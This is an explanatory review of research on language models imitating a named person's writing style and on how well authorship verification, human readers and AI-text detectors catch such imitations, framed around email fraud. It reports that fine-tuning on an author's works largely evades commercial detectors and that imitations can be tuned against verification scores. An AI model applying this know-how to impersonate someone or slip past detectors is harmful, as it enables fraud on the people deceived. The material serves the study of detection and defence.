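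Two of the neural networks, STAR and LUAR, rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than ordinary texts by other people. On the Enron emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher for imitations. Since a rate can't exceed 100%, LUAR rejected at most 59% of the emails that came from a different employee. The rejection rate for n-gram tracing was 40% higher for imitations, so it rejected at most 71% of those emails. A verification report may therefore be less useful against a colleague who types the email himself than the results for GPT-4o suggest.

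### Too much variety

Zeng and Nini offer an explanation for these results. GPT-4o's texts were more varied than the writing they imitated. They contained more different words for their length and were harder to compress, which means that they had less repetition. They also had higher entropy, a measure of how evenly a writer spreads their choices:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of each choice. Someone who ends nine emails in ten with "cheers" and the tenth with "thanks" has an entropy of about 0.47 bits for that habit. A model that uses five different endings equally often has an entropy of 2.32 bits. Each of the model's endings may look plausible by itself, but together they don't reproduce the person's habit.

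Most of the models in Gupta and Ishihara's experiment repeated the reviewers' wording too little, whereas Jamie Starbuck overused his wife's semicolons when imitating her. GPT 5.2 reused two or three sentences across all its reviews under each prompt, far fewer than the 58 matches in the reviewers' own writing. The detailed prompt discouraged copying, but GPT 5.2 hardly repeated anything even under the short prompt, which did not.

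Excess variety directly lowers n-gram tracing's score, because the method looks for repeated sequences. The success of STAR and LUAR is harder to interpret. Zeng and Nini suggest that these networks may partly be detecting signs of machine writing in general. Gupta and Ishihara found that such signs are easy to detect. A program using only word frequencies could tell the six models and the human reviewers apart with about 87% accuracy. Part of that accuracy probably comes from typography, though. Several contractions appear twice in the program's list of most useful words, as they would if some sources used curly apostrophes and others straight ones.

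### Differences between genres

In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) report results for email that look very different. They gave six models five writing samples by each of 400 authors and a summary of another text by the same author, then asked for a new version of that text. Verification software compared the new version with the original. A second program tried to identify the author from everyone in the collection, and its answer counted as correct if the author was among its first five guesses. The researchers used four of the models for this identification test and also ran those four without any samples.

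| Genre | Accepted as same author, five samples | Accepted, no samples | Author in first five guesses, five samples | Author in first five guesses, no samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 95–97% | 93–94% | 87–93% | 84–88% |
| Email | 96–97% | 85–86% | 56–62% | 27–29% |
| Online forums | 50–66% | 49–57% | 26–36% | 19% |
| Blogs | 17–21% | 8–10% | 38–44% | 16–20% |

The models learned something about how each person writes from the samples, but much less than the acceptance rates suggest. The software accepted 96% of emails from models given samples, but it also accepted about 85% from models that had never seen the person's writing. Those models knew only what the email was about, so the software must have relied heavily on content. The samples raised the acceptance rate by about 11 percentage points for email and about 3 for news. In the author-picking test, they roughly doubled the success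 rate for email.

This probably explains most of the conflict with Zeng and Nini, who used the same Enron collection. Their imitations had someone else's content, and they hid the topic words for half of their methods. For a forged email, the results of Wang and colleagues apply to an impostor who already knows what Martin would have written about, while Zeng and Nini's apply to one who knows only his style.

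Both studies found that casual writing is harder to imitate than business email. Office emails follow conventions that models can reproduce well, and they leave less room for personal habits. They also give an analyst less evidence of who wrote them, as LUAR's trouble with Enron employees suggests. Both points favour the fraudsters behind business email compromise. Collecting more of the target's writing seems to help them little, since Wang and colleagues found almost no change between two samples and ten.

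### A contrary result

*How Well Do LLMs Imitate Human Writing Style?* (Jemama and Kumar, 2025) reports far more successful imitation. The study tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download, on academic essays. When a model had one paragraph as a sample, 68% to 95% of its imitations passed verification. With two paragraphs, 91% to 100% passed. The rate was 97% to 100% when a model continued an essay from its first half, and 7% or less when it had only a statistical description of the author's style.

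Jemama and Kumar's verification software was 97.5% accurate on human writing, but it may have learned to recognise shared topics rather than authors. They treated the first and last 500 words of each essay as a pair by the same author. Such a pair shares a topic as well as a writer, while passages from two different essays usually share neither. The software also relied partly on a network that Gupta and Ishihara used to measure whether two texts have similar meanings. A model that continues an essay will stay on its topic, so it could pass the test without copying the writer's habits.

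Jemama and Kumar told the models to change the topic when they gave them sample paragraphs, which is the best reason to think that some of the similarity came from style. But they do not report how much the topics changed, and an essay on a neighbouring topic would keep much of the vocabulary. Their results show that this kind of verification is easy to fool, but they are weaker evidence that the models reproduced anyone's idiolect.

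The imitations were also more predictable than the human essays. Jemama and Kumar measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts the next word less well, and the human essays scored about twice as high as the generated ones. This is compatible with Zeng and Nini's finding of too much variety, because a model can use many different words over a page and still choose, at each point, a word that another model would predict.

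### Stronger attacks and newer models

Prompting a model with a few writing samples is a fairly weak attack. *Masks and Mimicry* (Alperin, Leekha and colleagues, 2025) reports that more strategic attacks with language models succeeded in impersonating writers up to 78% of the time against one verification model. Zeng and Nini point out that an attacker could also use the verification software's scores to improve an imitation. Neither their study nor Gupta and Ishihara's tested this, or fine-tuning a model on one author's writing, which has produced convincing imitations of novelists.

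The models in these tests are also out of date. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and those Gupta and Ishihara tested between December 2025 and January 2026 have since been superseded. In an earlier study, *Unveiling Identity Deception in Cybercrime* (2025), Thompson and Ishihara tested ChatGPT versions 3.5 and 4 using 50 Amazon reviewers. Zeng and Nini describe the result as a failure in which ChatGPT fell back on its own exaggerated vocabulary. Apart from Gemini's copying, the later models did little better at passing as a particular reviewer. This is some evidence that more capable models are not automatically better at imitation, but it is weak evidence about a model trained to follow a user's style closely.

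### Machine traces in a person's own messages

Verification can also reject a message that the named person approved, as in the earlier example where Martin had a chatbot smooth out his draft. Baumler, Bao and colleagues, in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), asked 81 people to write personal texts such as wedding vows and apology letters. Each person wrote two texts alone and four with an OpenAI model. For those four, they gave the model the details and edited its draft of about 150 words to sound like themselves.

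Editing moved the texts towards the participants' unaided writing by about half a standard deviation, as measured with LUAR, and away from typical machine text by slightly less. The texts moved more towards the style of the person editing them than towards other people's, so the participants were adding something of their own. Some changed the punctuation or simplified flowery sentences, and some added religious phrases or what looked like typing errors. But the edited texts were still much closer to machine writing than to the person's own, by 1.43 standard deviations.

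The writers did not seem to notice the difference. They rated their edited drafts and the texts they had written alone as equally typical of their style. Their ratings correlated only weakly (0.24) with LUAR's measurements, and LUAR may measure features that people don't consider part of their style. Baumler and colleagues also had only two unaided texts per person for comparison, both written for different tasks, so they may have underestimated how much of each person's style survived.

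If all the known samples of Martin's writing date from before he began using a chatbot, an analyst is more likely to reject his genuine emails. The analyst would also need some emails he is known to have written with AI, to see whether the disputed one is unusual for the way he writes now.

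## Experiments on whether readers accept an imitated voice

Jamie Starbuck's emails in his wife's name convinced her family for years, although he didn't use semicolons as she did. Experiments with language models have had similar results. Verification methods reject most prompted imitations, but readers often accept them, including some people who know the supposed writer well. The questions put to readers varied between experiments, though, and only some were about whether a named person had written the text.

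### Politicians on *Question Time*

*Question Time* is a BBC television programme in which politicians, journalists and other public figures answer questions from an audience. In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) took 520 answers that 112 guests gave in 2020 and 2021. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo answer the same questions while impersonating each guest. The model received the first paragraph of the guest's Wikipedia article but no samples of how the guest speaks. Any other information it had about the guest came from its training.

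The researchers recruited 948 people as a representative sample of British adults and told them only that the material came from the programme. Some participants saw one answer at a time, with the guest's name, and rated its authenticity from −2 to 2. The real answers averaged 0.47 and the imitations 0.95.

Cohen's d expresses a gap like this as a multiple of the typical spread in the ratings:

d = (0.95 − 0.47) / 0.73 = 0.66

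By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Other participants saw the real answer and the imitation side by side and judged which was more authentic. They still leaned towards the imitation, but only by 0.20 points (d = 0.22). The journal version, *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2026), measures the same two effects with a rank-based correlation and gets 0.55 and 0.28. It calls the first effect large and the preprint called it medium, but both versions use the same ratings.

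People told that a quotation comes from a television debate may simply believe it. To check for this, the researchers showed a third group of participants a short biography of the speaker with each answer. Some answers were real but carried the name and biography of another guest, picked at random.

| Answer shown with a biography | Average rating (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Imitation, under the name of the guest it imitated | 0.65 |
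| Real answer, under the right name | 0.46 |
| Real answer, under the wrong name | 0.09 |

The participants did pay attention to the name, since the same kind of answer scored 0.37 points lower under the wrong one. But real answers shown under the wrong name still averaged 0.09, slightly on the believing side of neutral, so this test is not very hard to pass. A wrong name also often means a wrong party or profession, so participants may have noticed that the opinions didn't fit the person without paying any attention to the voice.

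Knowing the guest seemed to make little difference. Raters who said they were at least somewhat familiar with the guest gave imitations an average of 0.80 and real answers 0.49. This comparison included only about 50 or 60 answers of each kind, too few to establish a difference in either direction.

### Answers the guests never gave

Participants who saw both answers also judged whether the two had the same content. They rated about half of the pairs dissimilar and about a third similar. These ratings were only weakly correlated with which answer seemed more authentic (−0.16).

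Two answers can differ without contradicting each other, so Herbold and colleagues read 50 of the 255 dissimilar pairs more closely. In 13, the guest and the model took different positions. In 14, the model answered a question that the guest had dodged, and in two the guest answered and the model didn't. The rest mostly made different arguments for the same conclusion. If the 50 are typical, the model took a different position from the one the guest had expressed in about 13% of all the imitations.

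Someone who wants to damage a politician's reputation needs readers to believe contradictory answers like these, and the study only partly shows that they would. The weak correlation covers all differences in content, including harmless ones, and does not isolate the contradictory answers. The positions also came from the model, and presumably suited the guest. Herbold and colleagues did not test answers expressing a position the forger had chosen, which could be much harder to believe.

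### Live speech against composed text

The guests were speaking live on television without time to prepare, and transcribed speech tends to ramble, while the model composed tidy paragraphs. Participants gave the real answers 0.15 for coherence and 0.22 for relevance, compared with 1.13 and 1.18 for the imitations. These gaps were about twice as large as the gap in authenticity. Perhaps participants marked the real answers down because the transcripts read badly. Five participants brought up the live setting themselves after learning that some answers came from a model.

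Herbold and colleagues accept that the setting could explain the lower coherence. They ruled out length and spelling mistakes as causes of the difference in authenticity, but these checks don't rule out rambling, which can occur in a transcript of any length, even one without spelling mistakes.

The wrong-name comparison is between speech and speech, so rough transcripts can't explain its gap of 0.37 points. The imitations led the real answers in the same group by only 0.19 points, and better prose could account for all of that. But participants who saw the real answer and the imitation side by side found the imitation much more coherent and only slightly more authentic, so they weren't treating coherence and authenticity as the same thing.

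The objection is strong against the claim that imitations seem *more* authentic than the originals, but weaker against the claim that people accept them, because the imitations' own average of 0.95 was close to "agree". A forger would more likely put out a written statement than a transcript, and politicians' real statements are polished too. A better experiment would therefore compare imitations with the guests' newspaper columns or press releases. The imitations might not seem more authentic than those, but readers could still believe them.

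### Novelists, with the original alongside

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested voice more directly by giving readers the imitated author's own writing. They chose 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood, Salman Rushdie and Han Kang. For each author, three writers from leading American creative-writing programmes wrote a passage of up to 450 words in the author's style, as did GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro. The writers and the models worked from the same material: 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the style, and an outline of a particular passage by the author.

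The same 28 writers served as trained readers, though they never judged their own work, alongside 516 college-educated general readers. The judges compared one human imitation with one AI imitation, both unlabeled. To judge style, they also read the author's original passage and chose the imitation that better captured the voice. To judge quality, they read only the two imitations and chose the better written one.

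The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, leaving out the passages that the imitations were based on. Each fine-tuned model wrote one passage, which was compared with the three human imitations of that author.

The study reports its results as odds ratios, and a ratio above 1 means readers chose the AI passage more often than the human one. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. After the model was fine-tuned, trained readers chose the AI passage as closer in style 74% of the time, so its odds were 0.74/0.26, or about 2.85. The odds for the human passage were 0.26/0.74, or about 0.35. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 8.1. The study reports 8.16, calculated from unrounded numbers.

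An odds ratio of 8.16 here means that readers chose the AI passage a little under three times as often as the human one, not eight times as often. The ratio counts the same preference twice, because every choice for one passage is also a choice against the other. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the trained readers' original preference for human writing as six- to eight-fold, but those readers chose the human passages only about two and a half times as often as the AI ones.

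| Readers and question | Odds ratio, prompted | AI chosen, prompted | Odds ratio, fine-tuned | AI chosen, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, closer in style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Trained, better written | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General, closer in style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General, better written | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

The percentages for fine-tuning are the study's own estimates, and those for prompting follow from the odds ratios by the same arithmetic.

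Trained readers could therefore tell that something was wrong with prompted imitations, and fine-tuning largely fixed the problem. General readers showed no preference on style when the models were only prompted, and they hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, general readers scored 0.10 for style and trained readers scored 0.58. These results may mean that many general readers could not tell which passage was closer in style and were largely guessing.

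The published comparison tested AI text against other imitations, never against the imitated writers' own work. Literary Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us*, a podcast conversation about this research, introduces it as showing that students preferred AI imitations to "the writers themselves" or couldn't tell the difference, which is a broader claim than the comparison supports. A reader could think that the model came closer to Atwood than a graduate student did and still not believe that Atwood wrote either passage.

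The comparison after fine-tuning was also uneven, because the models had trained on everything the author had published, while the human imitators had 20 excerpts. This weakens any claim that AI is the better mimic, but it doesn't matter much for judging the risk of impersonation, since a forger with the books can use all of them.

The experiment used only one fine-tuned passage for each of the 30 authors, so an unusually good or bad passage could change the result for that author. Such passages probably didn't change the overall result, because the fine-tuned model beat the human imitators on style for 29 of the 30 authors. The median author's model won 83% of the choices, though general readers made seven-eighths of the choices.

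Tony Tulathimutte was one of the harder authors to imitate. In the University of Michigan School of Information's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Dhillon gives two possible reasons: Tulathimutte has published fewer books, and his writing mixes internet slang, transgressive humour and sudden changes of tone. The second reason seems more convincing, because across the 30 authors the amount of training text was almost unrelated to how well the imitation did.

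Fine-tuning, at $81 per author, changed the results of AI-text detectors even more than the judgments of readers. Pangram's flag rate fell from 97% to 3%, or just one of the 30 fine-tuned passages, and it flagged none of the human passages. GPTZero's flag rate fell from 91% to zero. But these were literary passages from a single fine-tuned model, so the figures may not apply to emails.

### Readers who know the writer

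Most people who receive a forged message from a friend or manager know the supposed sender much better than a television viewer knows a politician. In an early experiment on informed readers, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, then asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions. For each question, participants tried to pick Dennett's answer out of five, the other four of which came from the model.

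*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) reports that 25 experts on Dennett's work succeeded 51% of the time. Guessing would give 20%, and the researchers had expected 80%. According to Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, nobody got all ten right and only one person got nine. The 302 readers of a philosophy blog did almost as well as the experts, at 48%. Ninety-eight ordinary participants, who took a shorter version, averaged 1.2 out of 5, which is close to guessing.

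The experts' 51% shows more skill than it may seem to, because someone who could always rule out three of the four imitations and then guessed between the last one and Dennett would score 50%. But a forger can generate several answers and send only the best, and on two of the ten questions at least one imitation got more votes from experts than Dennett's real answer did. Experts and blog readers had similar scores, which suggests that years of studying one writer add little to a general feel for how philosophers argue.

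In *The Wade Test*, Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand (2024) trained an AI system on a chief executive's earlier communications and tested whether employees of the firm could tell its answers from the executive's own. The employees correctly identified the AI answers 59% of the time, somewhat better than chance.

This experiment is the closest of these to business email compromise. Employees mistook about four in ten of the AI answers for the chief executive's, even though they were trying to tell them apart, which people reading their email usually aren't. A forged payment request might be easier to spot than these answers because it makes an unusual demand, or harder because it can be very short and leave little voice to judge.

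Employees also rated answers as less helpful when they believed AI had written them, whether or not it had. This presumably lowered the ratings of some of the executive's real answers. Choudhury and colleagues found the same effect in a second study, in which a general audience read real and imitated statements from various chief executives. Labelling a statement as AI-generated lowered its rating even when the label was false.

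The novelist Vauhini Vara informally tested whether seven readers could tell her writing from that of a model trained on her work. Chakrabarty had agreed to let her compete with the model, and she used passages from a novel she hadn't yet published. One of the readers, the novelist Karan Mahajan, has known her and her writing for decades, but he couldn't tell her passages from the model's.

Seven readers are far too few to estimate an error rate, and Vara told Literary Hub that she had chosen some passages she thought could pass for AI. The test still offers some evidence that a model can imitate a writer beyond the work it has seen. The model had never seen the new book, and Vara prides herself on doing something different with each project, but the model's passages were close enough to hers to confuse an old friend.

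In the same conversation, the novelist V. V. Ganeshananthan described a student essay that quoted a sentence from her book *Brotherless Night*. The sentence sounded like her, but she didn't remember writing it. She searched a copy of the book, and it wasn't there. It is unclear how the sentence got into the essay, but she couldn't tell from the style alone whether she had written it.

### Suspicion without a prompt

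In the Dennett experiment and the Wade test, participants were looking for a machine. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked how readers judge a message when nobody has mentioned AI. They showed 647 Americans an email in one of four imagined situations, which ranged from personal to professional and from close relationships to strangers. They told one group that the sender had written the email, another that AI had generated it, and a third that it could be either. They told the fourth group nothing about its origin. All participants then gave their impressions of the sender.

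Zhu and Molnar compare the results with a simple model of a reader who doesn't know how a message came about:

I = p_H · I_H + p_AI · I_AI

Here I_H is the reader's impression of someone known to have written the message, I_AI is the impression of someone known to have generated it, and p_H and p_AI are the probabilities the reader assigns to each case. Suppose a reader would rate the sender 80 out of 100 for writing an apology and 50 for generating it. If she thinks there is a one-in-three chance that AI wrote it, her rating should be 70. If she gives 80, she is behaving as if that chance were zero.

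That is roughly how the fourth group behaved. Participants who knew that AI had generated the email judged the sender much more harshly. Those told nothing about its origin formed almost the same impressions as those who knew that a person had written it. Even participants told that it could be either judged the sender more favourably than Zhu and Molnar thought warranted, given that 46% of the whole sample had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. That figure makes it hard to justify treating the probability that a message is AI-generated as near zero, although the share of such messages may be well below 46%, since someone may have used a chatbot for only one email in fifty.

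In an article for The Conversation, Molnar describes two experiments with more than 1,300 participants in all. People called the sender of a message "lazy" or "insincere" when they knew that AI had produced it, but "genuine" or "thoughtful" when they thought a person had written the same words. Frequent users of AI judged the sender slightly less harshly than others did when they knew AI had been used, but they were no more suspicious than anyone else when they didn't know.

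The uninformed participants probably didn't think about whether AI was involved. It is unlikely that they suspected it and didn't mind, given how harshly the informed group judged. Molnar had seen something similar in a study from May 2021, in which people judged the risks that others took during the pandemic, such as eating indoors. If nobody mentioned vaccination, they were as lenient as if they knew that the person was vaccinated, and they became stricter once a prompt raised the question.

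Suspecting fraud takes a further step, because a reader who wonders whether AI wrote an email from Martin may still assume that Martin sent it. Zhu and Molnar's participants had no reason to doubt who the sender was, and they were reacting to imagined emails with no money at stake. Someone asked for a large payment has more reason to be careful. The study's results concern what readers notice by default, and field trials would be needed to test whether people do what a false message asks.

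The penalty for admitting to AI use also gives honest senders a reason not to disclose it. If most people hide their use of AI, readers get little practice at noticing it.

### What readers go by

The *Question Time* imitations differed measurably from the real answers. The guests used phrases such as "I think" about once every four sentences, and the model about once every twenty. The model turned actions into abstract nouns twice as often as the guests did, and its answers repeated 56% of the significant words in the question, compared with 20% for the guests. A program that Herbold and colleagues tried distinguished the imitations from the real answers with 89% accuracy. These differences do not seem to have made the imitations less believable to the participants.

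The model also used a much wider vocabulary than the guests did. Zeng and Nini found the same excess variety in GPT-4o's imitations of private people. Readers may therefore overlook a feature that counts against an imitation in a forensic test, or even like it, because varied wording reads well.

Coherence may have worked in the same way. After Herbold and colleagues revealed which answers came from the model, 98 of the 248 participants who left comments praised the quality of the AI answers or called them better than the human ones. Only seven said the answers were so coherent that they had suspected AI.

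When readers do look for signs of a machine, they often look for the wrong ones. *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023) cites earlier results in which people could tell GPT-2's writing from human writing 58% of the time, but GPT-3's only 50% of the time, no better than chance. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) investigated why in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*. In six experiments, 4,600 participants could not tell whether a person or a model had written profiles for job-seeking, dating and home-rental websites. They took the word "I", contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, although these were poor guides. The researchers could use these assumptions to select AI-generated profiles that people found more human than those written by humans.

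Readers in those experiments judged whether a human wrote a text, not whether a specific person did. But a reader who treats a warm, informal tone as a sign of sincerity could make the same mistake with a message sent in a friend's name.

Readers seem to rely mainly on whether the content suits the person and whether the text reads well. In the wrong-name comparison, an answer lost credibility when it came with somebody else's biography, which supports the first part. For the second, Dhillon says that the general readers in the fiction study tended to weigh clarity and flow more heavily, while the trained readers objected to stock metaphors, over-explained emotions and unearned smoothness. None of these experiments varied content and style separately, so this account is an inference. Researchers could test it by giving readers two messages, one that matches only the person's opinions and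 one that matches only their style.

Readers who notice a lapse in style may also explain it away. Mahajan told Literary Hub that if a new book by Vara had a weaker voice and a better plot, he might suppose that she had toned down her style, and might even prefer it. People make similar allowances at work. If an email from Martin is unusually formal, Ruth may decide that he is in a bad mood or that a lawyer is copied in. She would find it harder to explain away a request from him to pay a deposit for a unit in a city where the firm has no business.

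The trained readers and the Dennett experts show that some people can tell when a voice is imitated. But the trained readers had the author's original passage beside the imitation, and the experts knew that only one of the five answers was real. Ruth could get part of the same advantage by comparing the new email with a few of Martin's old ones, though she would first need a reason to doubt the email.

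## Tests of software that flags machine-written text

An AI-text detector could give Ruth, the bookkeeper, a reason for doubt that she would otherwise not have. The leading commercial detectors catch nearly everything a model writes in its default style and rarely flag human writing. They miss more when a model imitates a named author, and are less reliable on texts as short as a typical payment request.

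### How detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable the wording is. Perplexity summarises in one number the probabilities that a language model gives to the words of a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th word. If four words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model were picking at random from four equally likely words each time. Models tend to produce words that other models also rate as likely, so low perplexity suggests machine writing. Some detectors also measure burstiness, which is how much predictability varies across the text.

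People also write predictable prose, especially in contracts and routine business letters, which makes this design less reliable. The result also depends on which model does the measuring. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector called Binoculars, which compares the perplexity of a text under two related models. It caught only 15% of the non-English AI samples in a multilingual test set.

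Other detectors are classifiers, which are neural networks trained on many texts labelled "human" or "AI" to predict the label. One open version of the detector Pangram is a small language model from Meta, retrained for this task. A classifier can pick up patterns that nobody thought to measure, but it is hard to explain why it flagged a particular text. Fortune (2025) points out that a classifier becomes less accurate when new text differs from its training examples, and those examples can quickly go out of date.

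The tests in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) included an outdated free classifier that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2 output. It wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages, depending on the genre. One detector's results are therefore a poor guide to another's accuracy, and a school or firm that picks a free tool at random could end up with a very inaccurate one.

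### Imitations of named authors

In July 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a test of three commercial detectors: Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. According to their makers, Pangram and Originality.ai are classifiers, and GPTZero relies on perplexity and burstiness. Pangram's makers also say they repeatedly search for human texts that their network wrongly flags and retrain it on them.

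The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words, five by each of 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. All of them predate 2022, so a chatbot almost certainly didn't write any. Epoch AI showed each author's five passages to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked each model for a new piece in the same style, on a subject of its choosing. For comparison, each model also wrote on the same subject from a basic prompt of a few words, with no author to imitate. This produced 297 imitations and 297 plain AI texts.

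| Text | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, wrongly flagged | 0% (0 of 495) | 0% (0 of 495) | 4% (19 of 495) |
| Plain AI, missed | 0% (0 of 297) | 1% (2 of 297) | 0% (1 of 297) |
| Imitations, missed | 10% (30 of 297) | 11% (32 of 297) | 18% (53 of 297) |
| Imitations of bloggers, missed | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitations of fiction writers, missed | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitations of scientists, missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

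The two zero error rates on human text are impressive, but the true rates could be higher. If the 495 passages were independent, a rate above about 0.6% would be unlikely. But a detector that misclassifies one passage by an author may misclassify others by the same author. Counting authors instead of passages, 99 without an error make only rates above about 3% unlikely. Originality.ai's error rate was 4% overall but 10% for fiction, which accounted for 16 of its 19 mistakes.

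The detectors missed at most one of the 99 plain scientific texts, so scientific prose isn't hard to classify in itself. Imitation made texts harder to detect, but the effect was uneven. Gemini's imitations of scientists accounted for 16 of Pangram's 30 misses. Pangram missed 48% of the texts in that group, and GPTZero missed 36%. These percentages are rough because each combination of genre and model had only 33 texts.

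Copying might explain part of Gemini's lead. Gupta and Ishihara found that an earlier Gemini model lifted whole sentences from the samples in its prompt, and a passage that contains an author's real sentences is partly human writing. Epoch AI doesn't report checking for copied sentences, so this is only a guess.

Pangram and GPTZero sometimes label text "Mixed" when it seems part human and part AI. Epoch AI counted these labels as misses because a model had written every word of the imitations. If they are counted as detections instead, Pangram's miss rate falls from 10.1% to 6.1% and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%. A firm that only wants to pick out messages for review would probably count them as detections.

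The study has other limits. It tested only one way of imitating an author, included no emails, and used only the detectors' default verdicts. The detectors were versions from June 2026, which their makers can change without notice. The study also didn't test whether the imitations would convince anyone who knew the author, so a text that Pangram missed was not necessarily a good forgery. Still, the detectors caught most of the imitations, which suggests that prompting a model with someone's writing usually leaves traces they can detect. Fine-tuning on an author's complete works seems to remove far more of these traces, since Pangram's flag rate fell from 97% to 3% in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues.

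### Length and the choice of threshold

Jabarian and Imas examined the effect of text length more closely. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and had each of four models write a matching set from plain prompts. The table gives the range of errors for two of the detectors across genres and, for missed AI text, across models.

| Type of text | Human wrongly flagged, Pangram | Human wrongly flagged, GPTZero | AI missed, Pangram | AI missed, GPTZero |
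|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels and résumés (about 800–1,000 words) | 0% | 0–0.5% | 0% | 0–3% |
| News and blogs (about 200–460 words) | 0–0.1% | 0.5–1% | 0–1% | 0–5% |
| Product and restaurant reviews (about 80–130 words) | 0.5–0.8% | 1–2.4% | 0–2% | 0.5–7% |
| Passages under 50 words | 0–2.5% | 0–3.3% | 0–22% | 0–44% |

The high miss rates in the last row come from news passages. There seem to have been only nine of those per model, so 22% means two misses. Over all the passages under 50 words, Pangram missed about 2% and GPTZero about 9%. Originality.ai did not score some of them because they were too short.

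Short texts are harder for a detector that measures predictability, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose each word is on average half a bit less predictable in human writing than in a model's, but individual words vary around that average by about 3 bits. The average over n independent words then varies by about 3/√n bits. For a 500-word passage, that is 0.13 bits, and a detector with its threshold halfway between the human and model averages would be wrong about 3% of the time. For the 22-word forged email to Ruth, the variation would be 0.64 bits, more than the half-bit gap between the averages, and the detector would be wrong about 35% of the time.

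Pangram did much better than that on short passages, perhaps because a classifier uses more than the predictability of the text. The test may also have been easy. One of the short AI texts that Jabarian and Imas print is a chatbot's polite refusal to make a joke, which hardly anyone would mistake for a person's own post. A forged request for a deposit would look more like ordinary office prose, and neither study tested anything like it.

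A detector's error rates also depend on the score threshold the user sets. For the table above, Jabarian and Imas picked the threshold that worked best for each detector in each genre, using the same passages they then tested, which makes the detectors look more accurate than they would be in use. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, and a firm could not know the right figure for its own emails in advance. With the threshold fixed at 0.5 throughout, Pangram wrongly flagged no human passages and missed 1% to 3% of each model's texts. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 0.1% of human passages but missed 37% of the texts by Claude Opus 4.

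They recommend that an institution first set a policy cap, the share of human writing it is willing to flag by mistake, and then compare how much AI text each detector misses at that cap. With a cap of 0.5%, Pangram missed at most 0.4% of any model's texts and Originality.ai missed between 1% and 23%. GPTZero missed everything, because about 0.7% of human passages scored as high as the AI ones and it could stay under 0.5% only by flagging nothing. With a cap of 1%, GPTZero missed no more than 3%.

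The right cap depends on what happens after a flag. A university that treats a flag as evidence of cheating can seriously harm an innocent student, so it needs a very low cap. A payments office that might only make a phone call after a flag could accept many more mistakes. This sample of 1,992 passages is too small to verify a very strict cap, because a single error is already a rate of 0.05%.

### False accusations

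The best-known evidence of unfairness comes from Weixin Liang and colleagues, who tested seven detectors in 2023 on essays by Chinese students for TOEFL, an English exam. The average detector wrongly flagged about 61% of the essays, and nearly 98% were flagged by at least one detector. The detectors rarely flagged texts by native speakers, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025). People writing in a second language may stick to common words and simple sentences, which have low perplexity. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin, a detector company, responded that its tool treated the two groups differently only on texts under 300 words. Autistic writers have also reported being falsely accused of using AI, but the evidence of bias against them is still anecdotal.

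Some free detectors are still very unreliable. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 of them on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing service between 2018 and 2022. The detectors' false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. The worst ones also flagged nearly every manuscript after a native speaker had edited it, so the cause is probably academic prose in general or a badly chosen threshold, not just non-native English. Among the others, editing raised one detector's false positive rate from 25% to 32% and cut another's from 17% to 8%. Park, Jeong and Kim tested no commercial tools.

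The old finding doesn't seem to hold for the commercial tools. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with at least five essays. Among people who applied before ChatGPT, GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay for 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram did so for 0.3%. The researchers found no evidence of a higher rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test.

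That result is reassuring for people who write English well enough to apply to such a programme, but it may not extend to beginners. With so few false positives, a modest difference between groups would also be hard to detect. The rates also depend on reading the verdicts cautiously. For GPTZero, the researchers counted only high-confidence "AI" verdicts, and the false positive rate per essay rose roughly tenfold when they included "Mixed" and less confident verdicts. Counting "Mixed" as a detection added no false positives in Epoch AI's test, because no human passage received that verdict, but it would have led to many more false accusations here.

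Refusing to use detection software doesn't prevent false accusations, because readers still guess which texts are AI-written. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. When the officers leaned towards judging an essay AI-written, GPTZero's classification differed about a third of the time. The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for essay quality and GPTZero's classification.

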